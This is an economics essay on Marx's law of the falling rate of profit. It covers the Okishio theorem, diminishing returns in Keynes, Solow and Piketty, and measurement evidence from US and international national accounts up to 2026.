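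The gap can be wide. In Lyu's main example, the general rate of profit starts at 38.7%, machines lose 8% of their value a year, and a new technique saves 35% of the labour in one industry. If the technique needs twice as much machinery as before, the general rate rises to 48.9%. The rate falls below its original level once the technique needs about 4.5 times as much machinery, but the technique still lowers operating cost until it needs 15.6 times as much. At eight times, firms still adopt it and the general rate drops to 30%. If machines lasted only one year, the two limits would coincide, which gives Okishio's original theorem.

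Lyu and Roemer disagree about whether firms ignore the return on capital when they choose a technique, though Lyu doesn't claim that Roemer made a mathematical error. Lyu points out that accounting standards normally treat interest as a finance charge, not a production cost, and that Marx also left profit out of what he called cost price. Okishio's original formula leaves out profit too. But in Okishio's model firms turn over all their capital once a year, so adding a normal return raises the cost of every technique in the same proportion and can't change which is cheapest. His formula therefore doesn't settle what firms should compare when machines last more than a year.

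Accounting rules are not much help either, because they govern how a firm reports its costs, not how it decides what to buy. Lyu's criterion oddly implies that a firm would pay any price for a machine that never wears out, even to save a single hour of labour, because the machine adds nothing to operating cost. Real firms usually have to borrow the money or take it from some other use. An owner who borrowed £100 at 20% to reduce operating cost by £10 a year would lose £10 a year. In *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, Li, Gu and Liang regard the return on shareholders' money as a key guide to investment decisions in practice.

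Lyu's result is more plausible if firms can borrow at much less than the rate of profit. At 5% interest, the same loan would cost £5 a year and leave the owner £5 better off, though the rate of profit on all the capital in the factory would still fall to 15%. Borrowing for this purpose makes sense only if the owner has no more profitable use for the money. Okishio and Roemer assume that firms always have one, because they can earn the going rate by building more factories of the kind they already have. If firms can't do this because they have run out of workers or customers, they may reasonably accept less on new investment. But then the shortage lowers the rate of profit, and this can happen without firms ignoring the return on capital.

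### A test on American data

Li and colleagues tested whether the theorem describes a real economy. They could not observe whether each new technique met Okishio's criterion or Shaikh's, because few countries record the physical inputs that firms use, and prices constantly change. So they estimated how mechanisation affected the rate of profit of American non-financial corporations between 1947 and 2018, controlling for real wages. They reasoned that if mechanisation raised the rate, firms must mostly have been choosing techniques that met Okishio's criterion.

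They measured mechanisation as fixed capital relative to labour, adjusted for changes in prices and wages, and the rate of profit as after-tax profit divided by the companies' net worth. Their model relates each year's rate of profit to the previous year's rate, and to mechanisation and real wages in both years. Including the previous year's values allows the effect of new machines to build up over several years. They also controlled for investment, mergers, the price of capital goods relative to labour, and the terms of foreign trade.

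They found that a 1% rise in capital relative to labour lowers the rate of profit by 1.8% of its own level in the same year, so a rate of 5% would fall to about 4.9%. They attribute the drop to the cost of installing machines, reorganising work and laying people off. After two years the total effect is positive, and in the long run the rate is 1.75% higher than it would have been. Two other ways of measuring capital gave long-run effects of 0.77% and 1.39%. All three long-run effects are statistically significant at the 1% level.

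This supports Okishio, but the estimate is large enough to warrant caution. Capital relative to labour nearly tripled over the period. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that this would have multiplied the rate of profit by more than six if nothing else had changed. The actual rate stayed between 3.1% and 7.9%, so rising wages and other forces must have cancelled almost all the gain. Real wages and mechanisation both rose fairly steadily for seventy years, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The study's estimates for wages are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

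Michl reports that other research has usually found "Marx-biased" techniques to be comfortably profitable by Okishio's standard. Such techniques would usually pass Shaikh's test too, because a technique that raises the rate of profit despite needing more capital must raise the margin. Deciding between the two tests would require cases in which firms knowingly bought machines that cut their costs but lowered their rate of profit.

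## Diminishing returns to capital in Keynes and modern growth theory

If capital keeps growing and the workforce doesn't, new machines go to workers who already have machines, and each one adds less to output than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. Outside Marxism, it is the usual explanation of why the rate of profit might fall as capital accumulates.

The lecture notes *The Capital-Labor Split in the 21st Century* illustrate diminishing returns to capital with an office where ten workers have ten computers. If a computer breaks, a worker stands idle. But an eleventh computer would be little more than a spare, and a twentieth would be almost useless.

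### Jevons and the last £1,000

The English economist William Stanley Jevons based his account of interest on this idea in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). By interest he meant the return on capital after allowing for risk and trouble. He imagined a borrower who wants £3,000. The first £1,000 is indispensable to his business, the second is less necessary, and the third will earn only the common 5%. The lender would like to charge 100% on the first, 20% on the second and 5% on the third, but he can't, because many others who earn 5% on their money would lend the whole sum for slightly more.

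If the three sums bring in exactly £1,000, £200 and £50 a year, the borrower pays about £150 in interest for capital that adds £1,250 to his income. Jevons thought the difference went to workers or consumers. All capital therefore earns what the last unit adds, so in this theory the marginal return is also the average rate of profit, as long as firms earn no monopoly profits.

Jevons thought of capital as a means of waiting. It supports workers until their product is finished, and a longer wait usually yields a larger product. He calculated the rate of interest as the extra product from waiting a little longer, divided by the whole product. If the product grows in proportion to the wait, a 10-year process pays 10%, a 20-year process 5% and a 50-year process 2%. Without "constant progress in the arts", by which he meant inventions, the rate would sink towards zero.

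He agreed with Smith and Ricardo that returns fall, but rejected Ricardo's view that high wages are the cause. He observed that output was often high in America and the British colonies, and that interest was high too because they had not yet accumulated enough capital to meet the demand for it.

### Keynes and the end of scarce capital

John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), hoped that returns to capital would fall nearly to nothing. He compared interest with the rent of land. Owners can charge for the use of either because it is scarce, but people can make more capital, unlike land. Keynes felt sure that it would not be difficult to build up so much capital that new investment earned very little, and he thought society might reach that point "within one or two generations".

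Machines would still have to earn back their cost. A machine that costs £100 and lasts ten years would need to bring in £10 a year, plus something for risk and for the skill of whoever manages it. But owners would no longer receive extra income merely because capital is scarce. Keynes called this "the euthanasia of the rentier" (a rentier is someone who lives on income from investments). He expected it to be gradual and to need no revolution.

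Ending the scarcity of capital depended on saving and investment. Keynes saw that people might stop saving while capital was still scarce, and proposed that the state could then save on their behalf. He also wanted the state to keep interest rates low and guide investment, because private investment might be too low to keep everyone in work.

Two generations have passed, and capital still earns a substantial return. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, estimated that the average pre-tax return on measured capital in the United States was 7.5% in 2013. Part of that return compensates investors for risk, which Keynes allowed for. But he gave no figures for how quickly returns would fall, and his argument takes little account of inventions that create new uses for capital.

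### From a capital-output ratio of 3 to 6

The modern version of the argument rests on two formulas:

gross return = capital's share of output / capital-output ratio

net return = gross return − rate of depreciation

Depreciation is the value that machines and buildings lose through wear and obsolescence. The capital-output ratio is the inverse of the output-capital ratio, so the gross return is again the profit share times the output-capital ratio. Here, though, output and profit include the money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment.

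Suppose capital's share of income stays at one third, so 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%. Suppose also that capital loses 5% of its value a year. The table shows the capital-output ratio rising from 3 to 6, with a fixed number of workers and no new inventions.

| | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 300 | 849 |
| Output before wear | 100 | 141 |
| Wages | 67 | 94 |
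| Profit before wear | 33 | 47 |
| Wear | 15 | 42 |
| Profit after wear | 18 | 5 |
| Net return | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Each worker ends up with 2.8 times as much capital and produces 41% more. Nearly all of the extra profit, and most of the old profit, goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Employers have more machines than people to run them, so they bid against each other for workers, as Smith described in thriving towns, and wages rise by 41%. Okishio's theorem does not rule out this fall in the rate of profit, since it assumes that real wages stay the same.

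The share of one third is a convention. Vollrath (2024), in *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor*, estimated that between 1996 and 2018 a 1% increase in American capital would have raised output by 0.24% to 0.37%. In the example, the net return would fall from 3% to −1% at the lower figure and from 7.3% to 1.2% at the higher one.

### Growth and impatience

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, people save a fixed fraction of their income, and technical progress stops the return on capital from falling. The progress is labour-saving in the sense that each worker can do slightly more than the year before. This has the same effect as adding workers, so capital can grow as well without becoming too plentiful.

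Suppose people save 10% of their income, net of depreciation, and income grows by 3% a year. On an income of 100, they add 10 to the capital stock. If the stock is 200, it grows by 5%, faster than income, and the ratio of capital to income rises. If the stock is 500, it grows by only 2% and the ratio falls. The ratio settles at about 3.3, where capital grows at the same 3% rate as income. In general, it settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so if growth halves to 1.5%, the ratio doubles to about 6.7. Piketty and Zucman (2014) use this formula in *Capital is Back* to explain why wealth has grown relative to income in rich countries.

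If capital's share of income is a third and depreciation is 5%, the net return would be 6.7% when income grows by 3% and 1.7% when it grows by 1.5%. Continual progress therefore keeps the return from falling further, and a slowdown lowers it. A single invention would raise the return only until capital caught up.

Solow's savers pay no attention to what they earn. If they saved 20% of their income while it grew by 1.5%, the same arithmetic would give a net return of −0.8%, and they would go on saving regardless. Real people would probably stop well before that. In the model that economists developed from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, people choose how much to save, and the return settles at

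net return = rate of impatience + (a multiple × growth of consumption per person)

The rate of impatience is the reward people want for waiting a year, even if they will be no richer by then. The multiple measures how quickly the value people place on an extra pound falls as they get richer. Someone who expects to be better off next year has less reason to give up a pound today, so he needs a higher return to do it. If impatience is 1%, the multiple is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the return settles at 5% (1% + 2 × 2%). If the return is above 5%, people save more, capital accumulates and the return falls. If it is below 5%, they save too little for capital to keep up with the economy, and the return recovers. With no growth, it would settle at 1%.

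Mill's minimum rate of profit is much like the floor on the return to capital in the Ramsey model, but it includes an allowance for insecurity that the basic model leaves out. Ramsey's model adds growth, so its floor is higher in an economy that is getting richer than in a stationary one. Both floors come from the behaviour of private savers, which is why Keynes wanted the state to save to push the return below them.

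### The elasticity of substitution

So far capital's share has stayed at one third. Whether it stays constant depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in the early 1930s. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital and firms respond by using 1% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1; if they use 2% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel, so the shares of capital and labour stay the same, as Zucman explains in *Econ 133*, a set of lecture notes.

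The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor also determines how fast the return falls as capital accumulates. When firms can easily use machines for work that people used to do, extra machines remain useful and the return falls slowly. If the elasticity is above 1, the return falls by a smaller proportion than the capital-output ratio rises, so capital's share of output goes up. The share goes down if the elasticity is below 1, because the return then falls by a larger proportion than the ratio rises.

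The table repeats the earlier rise from 3 to 6 with different elasticities. In every case capital's share starts at 33% and the net return at 6.1%. The last column shows the gross return if capital per worker grew without limit.

| Elasticity | Capital's share at a ratio of 6 | Gross return | Net return | Gross return with unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.8% | −2.2% | 0% |
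| 1 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 47% | 7.9% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 53% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The return to capital has a positive floor when the elasticity is above 1 because machines can then produce something without any workers. Once there are enough machines, workers make little difference to output, and each new machine adds about as much as it could produce alone. With an elasticity of 2, capital's share grows with the square root of the capital-output ratio. If the share is a third when the ratio is 3, it would reach 100% at a ratio of 27. The share can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 27, and every unit of capital produces at least 1/27 of its value a year, or 3.7%. The output-capital ratio, which Marx relied on as a ceiling, therefore stops falling before it reaches zero.

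Even with a positive floor on the gross return, the owner can still lose money after depreciation. If a machine earns a gross return of 3.7% a year but loses 5% of its value annually, its owner takes a loss. In this example, the elasticity must exceed about 2.4 for the floor to cover depreciation.

### Piketty's forecast and Rognlie's reply

The French economist Thomas Piketty relied on a high elasticity in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). He expected growth to slow, capital to rise relative to income, and capital's share to rise with it. The economist Raval points out that Piketty's model predicts a rising share only if the elasticity is high enough. Piketty also expected the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate to widen, which would help old fortunes outgrow the economy.

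His evidence was that capital's share rose along with the ratio of wealth to income. In the eight rich countries that Piketty and Zucman studied, the ratio rose from 200–300% in 1970 to 400–600% in 2010. They attributed this partly to slower growth and partly to a long recovery in asset prices. The price recovery weakens the inference, because higher house prices increase measured wealth without adding any housing.

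Rognlie objected that the elasticity is always lower when one measures income after depreciation, as Piketty did. If the gross return falls from 10% to 8% and depreciation is 5%, the net return falls from 5% to 3%. The gross return has fallen by a fifth, but the net return has fallen by two-fifths. For the United States in 2013, Rognlie estimated that the net elasticity was about 0.74 times the gross elasticity, so the gross elasticity would have to be above roughly 1.35 for accumulation to raise capital's net share. Of 31 sources in an earlier survey of estimates, five found a gross elasticity above 1, and only two of those remained above 1 after this correction.

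For slower growth to widen the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate, as Piketty predicts, the net elasticity of substitution must be higher still. Starting from a return of 7.5% and growth of 2.5%, Rognlie showed that it would have to exceed 3. If it were 1, halving growth would eventually halve the return as well, to 3.75%, and the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

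He then broke down capital income by source in seven large rich countries, leaving out government. Between 1948 and 2010, income from housing rose from about 3% to 9% of net income. Income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%, with a steep drop in the 1970s and an incomplete recovery. If people were simply accumulating more capital and replacing workers with it, the increase should have appeared in factories and offices too. Much of the income from housing isn't paid in money, because national accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves and count that rent as income.

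Rognlie's own explanation was that homes had become more expensive to build and land scarcer. This is closer to Ricardo than to Piketty, since the extra income comes from scarcity. The American figures only partly support it. More of the measured rise came from the houses than from the land under them (in part because national accounts leave out gains in land prices), and total income from land of all kinds seems to have fallen. But the evidence against Piketty doesn't depend on this explanation. American corporations' spending on equipment and buildings can't account for the recent rise in their capital share either. Most of that rise was profit beyond a normal return on the assets Rognlie could measure.

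Piketty has since backed away from the model. Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* quotes him telling critics, "I do not believe in the basic neoclassical model". He said he used its language to reply to people who think that everything would be fine if the world worked that way. His 2016 post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, called for treating different kinds of capital separately and paying attention to housing, land use and intellectual property. This is a sensible response to Rognlie's findings, but it removes the simple mechanism behind Piketty's original forecast.

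### What the estimates show

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The estimates average 0.9, which is too high because researchers are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results, and a small, noisy study can produce one only by finding a large elasticity. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues prefer 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. The 0.3 figure depends on trusting comparisons between industries more than comparisons between countries, and studies that use data on firms' demand for capital more than those that look only at labour.

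Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, used 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. The two teams disagree about the size of the elasticity, but both find that it is below 1. With either set of figures, accumulating capital without new technology would lower the return faster than in the first example, and capital's share of income would fall.

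However, an average over all capital may hide differences between types of capital. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that in a group of European countries, computers, communications equipment and intellectual property such as software substitute for labour with an elasticity above 1, while the elasticity for buildings and traditional machinery is below 1. For all capital together, the estimate is below 1 but has been rising. An earlier draft, Jerbashian (2024), put it above 1, so the estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated.

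According to the draft, computing and communications equipment loses about 20% of its value a year and intellectual property 24%, compared with 3.6% for traditional capital. The capital that replaces workers most easily therefore also wears out or becomes obsolete fastest, so Rognlie's point about depreciation applies especially to it.

Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, argues that past studies disagreed partly because they left out materials, imports and offshoring, which displace labour more than capital. When these are included, firms' use of capital relative to labour responds 40% to 80% more strongly to the price of labour than to the price of capital, so no single elasticity can describe both responses. All of these estimates are based on data about past technology, so they can't show how easily AI will replace workers.

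### Marx compared with Solow

Marx and the growth theorists both connect a falling rate of profit with more capital per worker, but they disagree about where profit comes from. Marx traces it to unpaid labour, while Jevons and Solow hold that machines add to output and that owners receive, for each machine, what the last one adds. Keynes accepted that capital could earn an income while it was scarce, but he thought interest rewarded "no genuine sacrifice".

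Technical change also has opposite effects in the two theories. In Marx's, it causes the rate of profit to fall because firms innovate by replacing workers with machines, while in Solow's it prevents the fall because labour-augmenting inventions effectively make labour more plentiful relative to capital. Faster innovation should therefore raise the rate of profit according to Solow, and eventually lower it according to Marx. In Solow's theory, returns diminish because workers are scarce, so wages rise as the return on capital falls, whereas Marx expected machines to create unemployment and hold wages down.

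EconoSpeak's *On Piketty "Not Reading Capital"* (2014) quotes Piketty's claim that Marx tacitly assumed zero productivity growth in the long run. The claim is odd, because Marx expected machines to make workers ever more productive. It makes more sense if output is measured in hours of labour, as Marx measured it, because new value then grows only as fast as employment. If saving keeps adding to the value of capital, the ratio of capital to new value rises much as it would in Solow's model without growth. But Piketty leaves out the cheapening of machines in his summary.

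### The Cambridge dispute

All of this assumes that one can measure the amount of capital before knowing the rate of profit. In the 1950s and 1960s, Joan Robinson and others at Cambridge in England denied this in a dispute with Solow and Paul Samuelson in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Looms and lorries can be added together only by price, and their prices include profit. The same machine, built with £100 of wages paid two years before it is ready, costs about £110 when the rate of profit is 5% and £144 when it is 20%. Samuelson conceded in 1966 that a lower rate of profit need not go with more capital per worker. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, return to the dispute and treat the relation between total capital and total output as a result of how many different producers interact. An eleventh computer in an office of ten people still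 adds little, but a law of diminishing returns to capital as a whole requires further assumptions.

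## Has the rate of profit fallen? Measurement and evidence

Economists estimate a whole economy's rate of profit from national accounts because nobody can observe it directly. Before they can divide profit by capital, they have to decide whose profit to count, whether to deduct tax and interest, and how to value old machines. Some of these choices change only the level of the rate, while others determine whether it appears to have fallen.

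### The American rate of profit in 2024

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts and calculates official rates of return once a year. According to BEA's *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026), nonfinancial corporations made a surplus of $2,958 billion in 2024 on capital of $27,734 billion, a return of 10.7%. The surplus is their profit before tax plus the net interest they paid and some small transfers. The capital includes buildings, equipment, software, research and inventories, valued at replacement cost, but not land or cash.

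Shareholders' profit is what remains after tax and interest. *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts this profit for the same corporations at an annual rate of $2,148 billion in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing that by the same capital gives a profit rate of 7.7%.

| What counts as profit and capital | Rate in 2024 |
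|---|---|
| Nonfinancial corporations, before tax and interest | 10.7% |
| The same, after tax but before interest | 8.7% |
| The same, after tax and interest | about 7.7% |
| Before tax and interest, with software and research left out of capital | about 11.7% |
| All nonfinancial businesses, before tax and interest | 14.3% |

The last row includes sole traders and partnerships, and their income accounts for most of the gap between 14.3% and 10.7%. A self-employed builder's earnings are partly pay for his own work, but the accounts don't separate that pay from profit. This helps explain why the measured return is 80.7% in construction and 3.0% in utilities. The problem is worse in earlier data, because more people worked for themselves. Duménil and Lévy, two French economists, found that corporate profits made up only about half of American businesses' non-wage income between 1948 and 1997.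 When a shopkeeper closes his shop and takes a job, some income that had counted as profit now counts as wages, so the measured rate of profit falls.

The row without software and research relies on some guesswork. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* implies that software, research and other intellectual property made up about 15% of private business assets other than housing in 2024. If the share was the same for nonfinancial corporations, excluding these assets removes $4.2 trillion of capital. Spending on new software then counts as a running cost, as it did in the American accounts until 1999, and depreciation of old software no longer does. If the stock grows by 5% a year, this lowers profit by about $0.2 trillion. In general, counting something as capital lowers the measured rate of profit whenever the growth rate of its stock is below the rate of profit.

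Housing makes a bigger difference to the amount of capital. American private fixed assets came to $70.3 trillion in 2024 in FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*, of which $35.9 trillion was not housing. BEA leaves homes out of its business returns. If economists include them, nearly half of the capital in their series has little to do with mechanisation, and they also have to add rents to profit, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

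### The American trend since the 1960s

BEA's before-tax rate for nonfinancial corporations peaked at 13.6% in 1965 and 1966. It fell to 6.9% in 1982 and was at 6.9% again in 2001, then rose to 11.4% in 2021 before slipping to 10.7% in 2024. The direction of change therefore depends on the years compared. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points from 1966 to 2024, but it rose by 3.8 points from 1982 to 2024 and showed no net change from 1982 to 2001.

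Few economists who study these figures dispute the fall before 1982. They disagree about what came after.

Duménil and Lévy estimated that by 1997 the rate of profit for American business had risen well above its low but was still only about half its 1948 level. They used a broad definition of profit and valued capital at replacement cost. They also extended the American series back to 1869. In their account, the rate fell until the early twentieth century, rose until mid-century, fell until the early 1980s and then partly recovered. The output-capital ratio rose during the second of these periods, when American factories were installing electric motors and assembly lines, which is evidence against the view that mechanisation must lower the ratio.

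In *The First Great Depression of the 21st Century* (2011), Shaikh found that the rate of profit of American corporations drifted down for about 35 years after the war, then mostly levelled out rather than recovering. He attributed the change to wages, which stopped keeping up with productivity in the 1980s, and calculated that the rate would have kept falling if wages had grown as before. He also argued that investors care about the difference between the rate of profit and the rate of interest. Interest on short-term US government debt fell from about 14% in 1981 to almost nothing after 2008, so borrowing to invest became much more attractive even though the rate of profit had changed little.

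Kliman saw no lasting recovery in the rate of profit. In *The Failure of Capitalist Production* (2011), he used BEA data on corporations but valued their capital at historical cost, which is what firms originally paid for it minus depreciation. He argued that a rate of profit should compare the money investors get back with the money they put in, and that investors never put in the replacement cost. He also objected to comparing 1982, the bottom of a deep recession, with later peaks.

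### Why inflation divides the two camps

Historical cost and replacement cost would give the same answer if prices never changed. With inflation, a machine bought ten years ago is on the books for less than it would cost now, so the historical-cost rate of profit is higher. If investment grows steadily, the relation is

historical cost / replacement cost = (growth + wear) / (growth + wear + inflation)

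Suppose investment grows 3% a year after inflation, capital loses 7% of its value each year, and firms earn a constant 10% on the replacement cost of their capital.

| Inflation | Historical cost as a share of replacement cost | Rate at replacement cost | Rate at historical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 56% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 83% | 10% | 12% |

If inflation drops from 8% to 2% and nothing else changes, the historical-cost rate falls by a third. It falls gradually, because firms take years to replace machines they bought at the old, low prices. American inflation came down this way in the early 1980s, so a real recovery in profitability could be largely invisible in a historical-cost series for many years afterwards.

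An investor who makes 18% while prices rise by 8% is no better off than one who makes 12% while prices rise by 2%. Replacement cost, or historical cost corrected for general inflation, is therefore the better measure for a trend that spans the 1970s and the 1990s. Kliman also calculated corrected rates and argued that they did not show a sustained recovery either. His objection to starting in 1982 holds whichever way capital is valued. On BEA's own figures, the rate was no higher in 2001 than in 1982.

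Some critics reject the official capital figures. According to Links' *The declining rate of profit*, the official figures put fixed capital at five to seven times the amount in firms' tax records. If the tax records were right, the rate of profit in 2024 would be above 50%. But tax records are a poor guide to what capital is worth, because tax rules let firms write off equipment faster than it wears out, and the records carry old buildings at old prices. And if the official figures were too high by the same factor every year, the trend in the rate of profit would not change.

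### Separating the pressure from the offsets

Marx claimed only a tendency, so a recovery after 1982 does not refute him if other forces produced it. In *Is There a Tendency for the Rate of Profit to Fall?* (2013), Basu and Manolakos tried to test for the tendency itself. They estimated the trend in the US rate of profit from 1948 to 2007 while holding constant four of the forces that Marx said slow the fall: the intensity of exploitation, wages pushed below their usual level, unemployment, and the price of capital goods. With these held constant, the rate fell by 0.2% or 0.3% of its own level each year. Over the whole period, that would take a rate of 12% to between 10% and 10.7%.

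This is the most direct test of the law so far, and the measured effect is small. The result also depends on what counts as an offset, a point on which Heinrich and Kliman disagreed. Holding the price of machines constant excludes part of the effect of technical progress.

Basu and Manolakos also found that the uncorrected rate behaves much like a random walk, in which each year's change is unrelated to how high or low the rate already is. A random walk can drift down for decades by chance, so a straight line fitted to sixty years of such data may be weak evidence of a tendency to fall, even if it fits well.

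BEA's figures allow a simpler check for recent years, using the two parts of the rate of profit. FRED's *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* puts nonfinancial corporations' output after depreciation at $12,575 billion in 2024. The figures for other years come from BEA's table.

| Year | Profit share before tax | Output-capital ratio | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 18.7% | 0.49 | 9.1% |
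| 2007 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 9.3% |
| 2014 | 22.8% | 0.44 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 20.4% | 0.45 | 9.1% |
| 2024 | 23.5% | 0.45 | 10.7% |

Between 2004 and 2024 the output-capital ratio fell, as Marx's law predicts, but the profit share rose by more and offset the fall. If the profit share had stayed at 18.7%, the rate of profit in 2024 would have been 8.5%. But nearly all of the fall in the output-capital ratio came before 2008, and it has hardly moved since, despite seventeen years of investment in computers and software.

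One industry does show the pattern Marx described. BEA's "information" sector covers software publishing, telecommunications, film and data processing. Between 2019 and 2024 its capital grew by 47%, but its mass of profit grew by only 18%, from $352 billion to $414 billion. As a result, its rate of return fell every year, from 13.5% to 10.9%, the lowest since 2002. Retail's rate of return rose from 11.9% to 15.3% over the same period.

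### The world since the nineteenth century

Maito compiled the longest international series of profit rates in *The historical transience of capital* (2014). He estimated profit as a percentage of fixed capital for 14 countries, in a few cases back to the nineteenth century, and found a clear downward trend with a partial recovery since the 1980s.

The early part of this long series is the weakest. No government measured its country's capital stock in 1870, so historians have reconstructed the figures from tax assessments, insurance valuations, censuses and guesses about how long buildings last. An error of a third in the capital stock would turn a true rate of 30% into anything from about 22% to 45%. Historians must also divide the incomes of farmers and craftsmen, who were then a large part of the population, between wages and profit, and counting more of them as profit raises the early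 rates. The starting date also matters, because on Crafts's figures a British series that begins in the middle of the nineteenth century begins after a long rise in the rate of profit.

Better data exist from 1960 onward. In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, Basu, Huato, Jauregui and Wasner combined national accounts from many countries into a single profit rate. It fell steeply from 1960 to 1980 and much more slowly from 1980 to 2019. As Marx's theory requires, they traced the fall to the output-capital ratio rather than the profit share, and they found the same pattern in separate industry data for 2000 to 2014. This is the best evidence in the law's favour, but it does not show that machinery was the cause. Solow's model predicts that the output-capital ratio also falls when growth slows and the saving rate does not fall, and growth did slow in most rich countries after the early 1970s.

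The choice of start and end dates can affect both the size of a measured fall in the rate of profit and the explanation for it. *La ley del descenso tendencial de la tasa de ganancia* (López-Espejo, 2025) studies Spain from 1960 to 2024. It measures constant capital as the country's total capital stock, variable capital as employees' pay, and surplus as the rest of GDP after depreciation, all adjusted for inflation.

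| Year | c/v | s/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6.84 | 1.07 | 13.6% |
| 1966 | 5.28 | 1.17 | 18.6% |
| 1974 | 4.38 | 0.87 | 16.3% |
| 1988 | 5.45 | 0.94 | 14.5% |
| 2013 | 7.76 | 0.84 | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 6.63 | 0.75 | 9.8% |

López-Espejo concludes that the law holds because the trend line for c/v slopes up and the one for the rate of profit slopes down. But c/v was slightly lower in 2024 than in 1960, so the whole fall in the rate of profit between those years comes from a lower rate of exploitation, which is not Marx's explanation. From 1974 to 2024, the rise in c/v accounts for about three-quarters of the fall.

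He suggests that exploitation seems to have declined because owners now extract income through rents, mortgages and privatised services. But his measure of surplus already includes rents and much of what banks earn, so this cannot be the main reason. The main reason may be a decline in self-employment. Spain had many small farmers in 1960, and his method counts all of their income as surplus. As they or their children took jobs, that income became wages and s/v fell. His measure of the capital stock also includes housing and public works, and Spain built a great deal of both before 2008.

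### Interest rates and the return on business capital

Smith used interest rates to track profits because he had no better measure. By that measure, returns have been falling for centuries. Schmelzing (2020), in *Eight centuries of global real interest rates*, collected loan and bond records back to the early fourteenth century and found that interest rates after inflation have fallen by between 0.006 and 0.016 percentage points a year. That is too slow to notice in a lifetime, but it adds up to between 4 and 11 points over seven centuries.

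Returns on shares and housing, which are riskier than government debt, show no lasting decline between 1870 and 2015, apart from the disruption of two world wars. *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) calculates what investors earned in 16 rich countries from dividends, rents and rising asset prices together. After inflation, shares and housing each returned about 7% a year on average, government bonds about 2.5% and short-term government debt about 1%.

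But the return on shares can hold steady while the rate of profit falls, because share prices drop when firms become less profitable, and whoever buys at the lower price may still earn 7%. Gomme, Ravikumar and Rupert used a measure closer to Marx's, dividing the after-tax income of American business capital by its value. In *Secular Stagnation and Returns on Capital* (2015), they found that this return had fully recovered from the recession of 2008 and 2009, at a time when the US government could borrow for almost nothing.

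In a simple growth model this should not happen. If savers can earn 8% by owning machines, they will keep buying machines instead of lending at 1%, until the return on machines drops. Economists have proposed several reasons why the two rates diverged.

Interest rates on safe loans can fall while the return on business capital stays the same. One reason is that the return on capital includes a reward for the risk of losing money. Ageing savers, foreign central banks and regulated banks have all wanted more safe assets since the 1990s, and the financial crisis made many other investors more cautious. If business capital earns 8% and investors ask for 4 percentage points to bear the risk, safe loans pay 4%. If they ask for 7 points, safe loans pay 1%, and business capital still earns 8%.

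The other is the difference between average and marginal returns. Suppose firms have 100 invested and earn 8 a year. If the best new project needs 10 and earns only 0.30 a year, or 3%, nobody will borrow at more than 3% to build it. Once it is built, firms earn 8.30 on 110, so the average is still 7.5%. National accounts measure the average, while interest rates depend more on what the next investment will earn. The average can stay above the marginal return because firms have market power, or because they own assets, such as brands, that the accounts leave out of capital.

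Neither explanation requires the rate of profit to change. BEA's rate also includes the interest firms pay, so a shift of income from lenders to shareholders doesn't affect it.

Cheaper borrowing was reflected in higher stock prices instead. BEA publishes the ratio of the market value of nonfinancial corporations' shares and bonds to the replacement cost of their capital. It was 0.47 in 1982 and 2.54 in 2024. Someone who bought every share and bond in 1982 would have earned 6.9% / 0.47, or nearly 15% a year before tax, because the market valued a dollar's worth of capital at less than half a dollar. In 2024 the same purchase would have earned about 4%, even though the rate of profit on the capital itself was higher than in 1982. The true figure for 2024 is somewhat higher than 4%, because share prices also reflect profits from abroad, which BEA's surplus leaves out.

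### The record profits of 2026

*AI and the profits boom* (Roberts, 2026) reported that American profits rose by $401 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to a record $4.3 trillion, and that margins reached 19.4%, the highest since the 1940s. Roberts is one of the Marxist economists who answered Heinrich and has spent years defending the law of the falling rate of profit, so he has little reason to exaggerate these figures.

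BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put the jump in profits at $400.9 billion. This is an annual rate, so the extra profit in the quarter itself was about $100 billion. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised the increase to $384.0 billion and reported a further increase of $206.0 billion for the third quarter.

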